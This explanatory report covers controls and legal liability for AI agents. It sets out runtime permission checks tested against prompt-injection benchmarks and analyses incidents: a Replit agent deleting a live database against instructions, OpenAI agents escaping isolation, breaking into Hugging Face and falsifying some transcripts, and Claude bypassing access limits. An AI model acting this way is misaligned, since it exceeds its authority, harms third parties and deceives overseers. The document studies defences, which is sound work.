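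*Bounded Agents* adds a memory of the current session. Ordinary software outside the model makes six checks before every action and refuses the action if any check fails.

1. The request comes from a verified member of the delegation chain.
2. The action is within the agent's scope and budget, and doesn't complete a prohibited combination with earlier actions.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current version of the policy.
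4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for that exact action and its details.
5. The system can record the action in a log that the agent can't alter.
6. The action fits the purpose the user declared at the start.

Authentication, in the ordinary sense, is only the first check. The fourth uses a score that combines how irreversible an action is, how much it affects and how sensitive its data are:

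impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × sensitivity

The organisation chooses the weights w and the score above which an action needs approval.

The tests assumed that the attacker would succeed in manipulating the model, so the results don't depend on the model resisting. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks described earlier, the tester inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, each case began with the agent about to make the harmful call.

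| Attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent, 544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (InjecAgent, 510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating data (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The direct-harm row shows the limit of the approach, since each remaining attack needed only one action, and that action was within the agent's scope. *Bounded Agents* leaves the details of individual calls to other controls. The report assistant has to read records and then send mail outside the company, so its user would have to allow that combination. The system might then treat Alice and Bob alike, unless an administrator had listed addresses as separate resources.

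The protection also depends heavily on the list of prohibited combinations. Removing one pair from the InjecAgent list raised successful data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Because the system's memory covers only one session, an attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another. On AgentDojo, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks with simulated human approval, and 13.9 fewer when the system refused every action that needed approval.

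*Bounded Agents* partly addresses the problem of the two purchases. An agent inherits the budget its parent has already used, and in one test the system blocked a third transfer when the budget allowed two. But the proof covers only a single chain from parent to child. Neither A nor B is the other's parent, so a company would still have to make sure that both agents' purchases counted against one shared budget.

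### Withdrawing one delegation among several

When a user withdraws one delegation, the system has to work out which other agents should lose access. Liu and colleagues treat agents as points in a network and delegations as arrows between them. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. If someone withdraws delegation e from network G, the agents that should lose the permission are

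T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where "reach" means all the agents that some path leads to, and "\" removes the second group from the first.

Suppose the report assistant and a billing agent both let the same reviewing agent read a set of invoices. If the assistant withdraws its delegation, the reviewing agent should keep access through the billing agent. A common rule cuts off everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation, which would stop the billing work too. When a chain of delegations crosses into another company, a system that searches only its own records may instead revoke too little, cutting off its own agent but missing the outside agent that depended on it.

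Liu and colleagues ran workflows in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals under different rules.

| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result |
|---|---|
| Remove only agents with no remaining path | 100% |
| Remove everything downstream | 35.7% |
| Remove downstream agents within one organisation | 49.0% |

The first rule defines the right result, so the 100% is true by definition, and the useful finding is how often the simpler rules differ from it. The rule confined to one organisation missed outside agents in all 880 cases where some should have lost access.

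A system also has to work out withdrawals together. If the assistant and the billing agent both withdraw, a system that handles each withdrawal separately might never remove the reviewing agent's access, because each withdrawal alone appears to leave that agent another path. In random networks, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tested.

*VERA* determines who should lose access but not how quickly they are told. Liu and colleagues leave other systems to handle late notices. Their rule suits only permissions that any one delegator can grant alone. If two managers must both approve, losing either approval should end the permission, even though another delegation path remains.

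### Replit's deleted database

Recent incidents allow a rough test of both sides of the argument. Investigators haven't rerun the incidents with different controls, so the judgements below about what would have stopped each one are inferences from public accounts.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, despite his instructions to make no changes. Better authentication would almost certainly not have helped, because the agent was the one he had chosen and it was using access it was supposed to have.

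A narrower scope that let the agent change only a test copy of the database would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases. A context check could also have worked if software had enforced Lemkin's freeze on changes instead of relying on the agent to follow it. Required approval might have stopped the deletion too, though people in the experiments described earlier approved many requests they should have refused.

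### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a harder test, because the agents worked around their limits. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation scored them. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

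The message board illustrates Zhou and Zhang's condition. The agents created it with only the permission they needed to install software packages. OpenAI's policy was to isolate the agents, but in the policy's terms, this permission also let them "exchange messages with other agents". An administrator looking for excess permissions might have found none, because installing packages was legitimate and the agents had the minimum access for it. The weakness was in the shared service, which hadn't been designed to keep its users apart.

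Verified identities would probably not have prevented the messages, since the service would have recognised each agent and let it continue. They might have helped OpenAI notice that supposedly separate agents were reading each other's material. Stronger isolation would have been more effective, and so would a check that blocked any agent from contacting a system outside its task. Human approval would have worked only if software beyond the agents' control had required it, because the agents had no reason to ask.

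METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale, which made their actions harder to trace. Signing each transcript with the agent's identity wouldn't have corrected this if the agent could still change what the transcript recorded. The log has to be kept somewhere the agent can't change it, as the fifth check in *Bounded Agents* requires.

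Authentication can become a target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents reached credentials for several of OpenAI's internal systems, and that in a separate run another model created a new administrator credential. A service would presumably have accepted that credential, although nobody had authorised it. Assuming perfect authentication rules out such cases, but a real organisation has to keep the means of issuing credentials away from the agents that use them.

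OpenAI has since grouped its security changes under network and access protections, confined execution, automated security testing and monitoring. Most of these are ways to limit or monitor what agents do, which fits the view that identifying the agents was not the main difficulty.

### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

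IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a form in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. The model left the fields for a name and contact details empty. Authentication couldn't have stopped the tip, because the site accepted anonymous ones. Requiring identification would have blocked Claude but might also have discouraged frightened witnesses. Letting the model read websites but not submit anything during the test would have been better. According to IANS, Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

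Authentication is more relevant to the data that required a token or a fee. The website restricted who could have the data, but Claude found a way around the restriction. If the site had checked for a valid token on every route to the data, it would probably have refused the request. This is the clearest case here of harm that better authentication could have prevented, although the website would have had to provide it, not the company running the agent.

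Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a context check in which a classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, even if the model's identity is not in doubt.

| Incident | Verified identity | Narrower scope | Context check | Required approval |
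|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | No | Yes, by excluding the live database | Probably, if software enforced the freeze | Possibly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, though it might have helped detection | Only with stronger isolation | Probably | Only if the agents couldn't bypass it |
| False police tip | No | Yes, by preventing form submissions | Probably | Probably |
| Data requiring a token or fee | Probably, if the website checked every route | Yes, by excluding the website | Probably | Possibly |

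The last three columns look better in hindsight than they should, because it is much easier to name the scope that would have stopped a known incident than to choose that scope beforehand without also blocking useful work. Even so, better identification would probably have prevented only one of the four incidents.

### When agents use credentials they find

Agents may also find credentials that nobody gave them, as they did inside OpenAI. A service will accept an ordinary bearer token from any agent that finds it. Tying each token to a private key, as described earlier, would stop an agent that found only the token. Stronger authentication therefore addresses a problem that narrower permissions for the agent's own account would miss. It would not help if the agent also found the key or misused its own credential.

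### What authentication is needed for

Authentication can't make up for fixed permissions that are too wide. It can't add a limit that someone left out of a credential, count purchases across agents, or show whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose.

Permissions that change during a task depend on authentication more than fixed ones do. An administrator can set a fixed limit once, before the assistant reads anything. If the assistant later asks to open a contract, the system has to confirm that the approval came from the user, give the new permission only to that copy of the assistant, and withdraw it when the report is finished. Authentication makes each step possible, but the decision about whether the assistant needs the contract has to come from the user or a policy she has approved.

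## Who answers in law when an agent exceeds its authority

If the report assistant sends the summary to Bob, the harm may fall on somebody who had no say in the assistant's permissions. For example, the summary might contain a supplier's confidential prices, and Bob might work for that supplier's main rival. If the rival then undercuts the supplier and wins a $400,000 contract, the supplier will want somebody to pay for its loss.

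Singapore's framework is voluntary, so the supplier can't sue the company for ignoring it. But in a negligence case, where a court decides whether the company took reasonable care, the supplier's lawyers could point out that the company had disregarded well-known advice. Whether the company must pay depends on its contracts, on the general law of negligence and on statutes, which differ between countries and rarely mention agents.

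### From the model's developer to the end user

Several companies may have supplied parts of the assistant, as IMDA notes of agents in general. Any of these suppliers, the deployer or the user could have contributed to the leak, and each would have an argument in its defence.

| Party | Possible contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model followed the line about copying in Bob | No model resists every injection, and the deployer knew that |
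| Platform provider | Its default settings allowed mail to anyone | The deployer could have changed them |
| Tool provider | Its mail tool didn't check recipients | The tool sent what the assistant told it to send |
| System provider | It sold the assistant without testing for this attack | The deployer connected it to confidential records |
| Deployer | It let the assistant read the prices and send mail | The vendor said the assistant was safe |
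| End user | She approved the message | The approval screen didn't show Bob's address |

All six defences could be true at once. Courts can often divide a loss among several parties at fault, but the supplier would first have to prove what each one did, and the companies it would be suing hold most of the evidence. The supplier is unlikely to sue the end user, because employers are usually liable for mistakes their employees make at work.

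### What contracts can and can't shift

The deployer's contract with the system provider can settle which of them bears the loss. The provider might promise to reimburse the deployer if the assistant mails anyone outside an approved list, but it might also cap its liability at a year's fees. If the cap were $50,000, the deployer would bear the remaining $350,000 of a $400,000 loss.

That contract doesn't bind the supplier, which never signed it. The supplier can still sue the deployer for the full $400,000, and the deployer then has to recover what it can from the provider, which may be unable to pay. A company also can't use a contract to escape its duties to a regulator, and consumer law in many countries overrides terms that would leave customers without basic remedies.

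Small businesses usually buy software on standard terms, so IMDA's advice to define responsibilities with vendors will be most useful to deployers large enough to negotiate.

### The deployer answers for its agent

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

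In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot told the customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

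The reasoning extends to agents because the deployer chooses the agent, sets its permissions and profits from its work, while outsiders can't tell how reliable it is. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also found Air Canada negligent because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A deployer that had tested its agent thoroughly might therefore avoid liability for a rare mistake.

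AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. If the supplier sued in California, the deployer could therefore blame the company that sold the assistant, but not the assistant itself.

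### The provider answers for a defective product

A deployer that bought a finished assistant may have had no way to discover its weaknesses, which is the main reason for making the provider pay. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

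Proving a defect in a language model could be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and it remains responsible for faults in updates it controls. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

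None of this would help the supplier, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. A company's lost contract doesn't qualify. The directive also excludes data used professionally, so it probably wouldn't have covered the database that Replit's agent deleted. A family whose agent deleted their photographs would have a better chance of compensation.

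It is also unclear what counts as a defect in an agent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and they may not be entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection when no developer can guarantee it. A claimant would probably do better to argue that the provider left out a check that ordinary software can apply reliably, such as a list of approved recipients.

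### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others, and it calls the person giving the authority the principal. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act. She has apparent authority when the other party to the deal reasonably believes she has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

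For example, a company might tell its office manager to spend no more than $500 on any order, but introduce her to a furniture shop as its head of purchasing. If she orders desks for $5,000, she acts without actual authority. The shop can probably still enforce the order because of how the company presented her, and the company can try to recover its loss from her. If the company learns of the order and keeps the desks anyway, it may also have ratified the purchase, meaning approved it afterwards.

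If an AI agent places the order instead, its credential may serve the same purpose as her job title. A "purchasing" credential with no limit gives the shop some reason to believe that the company authorised a $5,000 order, but the shop has little excuse for accepting that order if the credential states a $500 limit. A missing restriction could therefore both let the purchase go through and leave the company legally bound by it.

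The legal analogy between AI agents and human agents is limited. Under the *Restatement*, only a person can be an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and a language model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of that, so a court would probably have to look at the user's instructions instead.

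An office manager who overspends may lose her job or have to repay the money, and knowing this makes her careful. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, so it also lacks this deterrent, and a person or company behind it always bears the loss.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones. An agent may know things its principal doesn't, may have wide discretion and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are to reward good work, monitor the agent and penalise breaches. Kolt argues that these may work poorly for systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He calls for new legal and technical infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability.

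Courts or legislatures could also adapt to AI agents the rule that an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. The supplier could then recover from the deployer without the proof of carelessness that *Moffatt* requires. Deployers would have a strong reason to keep permissions narrow. The rule would be harsh on a small firm whose vendor had concealed a flaw, unless the firm could recover its loss from the vendor.

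Even without a new rule, the deployer is the best party for the supplier to sue, because it held the prices and chose to let the assistant send mail. If the deployer had also signed a confidentiality agreement, the supplier could sue for breach of contract and might not need to prove negligence.

### Duties of oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies supervise certain AI systems, and it can affect liability indirectly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six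 months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify as high-risk, but the report assistant wouldn't.

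The AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. However, under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on civil liability for AI, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### When the website refuses the agent

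An agent can follow its user's instructions and still use a website without the owner's permission. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label sent with each request, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

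Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, supported Amazon's position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a platform could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords.

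In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. On her reasoning, the user's permission wasn't enough. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

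The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Comet sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

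FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Comet and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

For now, a user's permission is probably enough under the anti-hacking law if the agent works through her own browser, as Comet does. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, which isn't a final judgment. It also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result could be different for an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its developer's servers.

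Neither *Moffatt* nor the Ninth Circuit's ruling treats software as a responsible person, but they point to different parties. Air Canada operated its chatbot, so the airline had to answer for it. The Ninth Circuit saw the shopper as the person using Comet, which shifts responsibility from the company that built the assistant towards her.

### Contract claims and the duty to identify an agent

A user's permission doesn't override the website's terms. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. He sees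 a difficult trade-off between websites' need for some power to exclude hostile visitors and the risk that people could face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if every site could set its own barriers.

An earlier dispute suggests that contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't unauthorised access. As Ropes & Gray point out, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

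Amazon is now relying more on contract. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation is unproven, but it could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon told users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

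The August ruling doesn't require an agent to identify itself. A website's terms might, although they are easier to enforce against a customer than against a developer that never agreed to them. A general duty for agents to identify themselves would help websites investigate fraud and limit what agents do. It would also make it easier for a shop to block every agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. A reasonable rule might require identification but restrict the grounds on which a dominant website could block agents. No court in these disputes has adopted such a rule.

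### California's suit against OpenAI

Responsibility is simpler to trace in the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so it can't blame a vendor. OpenAI has also acknowledged the central facts. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company's statement that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

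California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint makes several further allegations, which Smalley (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*:

- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments and training.
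- It ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their test environment.
- It misled the public about its safety practices, and gave investigators little beyond public information.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its practices are a public nuisance. These are claims for a court to decide. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

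Foreseeability could be important to the case. AB 316 would probably prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but not from arguing that nobody could have predicted what they did. Evidence of earlier escapes would weaken that argument.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up its profits from them, restore money others lost and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. It could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

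### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission hasn't yet opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was looking into both companies after their agents hacked other companies. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

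Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some argue that this covers the companies' evaluations. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test anything on Hugging Face's servers, but it would be odd if the law treated a company more leniently for failing to contain an agent than for testing it openly.

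A fine wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. As a company, it couldn't use the Product Liability Directive.

### What records of delegation would prove

South and colleagues distinguish authentication and authorisation from auditability, which lets everyone involved check that nobody has altered a credential or the claims in it. A signed delegation record could settle certain points in some of these disputes.

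| Question in dispute | What the record could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user authorise the action? | The limits approved with her key | Whether she understood them, or someone else used her key |
| Could a shop rely on the agent's authority? | The limits the shop received | Whether relying on them was reasonable |
| Did the website accept the agent? | Whether the agent identified itself | Whether the website agreed |
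| Was the agent defective? | Which agent acted | Whether a safer design was possible |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | How much authority the agent had | What the company knew beforehand |

Even perfect delegation records would have changed little in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because Judge Chesney accepted that customers had given permission. The dispute was about whether Amazon's refusal overrode that permission. A record of the route Comet's requests took would be more useful.

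California's case depends more on what OpenAI knew and when. Test results, internal warnings and reports of earlier escapes would be better evidence of that than any token. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion.

A delegation record could be very valuable to the supplier. It might show that the user approved sending the summary only to Alice, while the user's employer gave the assistant permission to email anyone. That would help clear the user and strengthen the case against the employer, so a company worried about lawsuits may not want to keep such precise records for long.

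The law doesn't always require deployers to keep an agent's logs for as long as an injured person can sue. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By the time that person sues, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the log that showed what its agent had permission to do.
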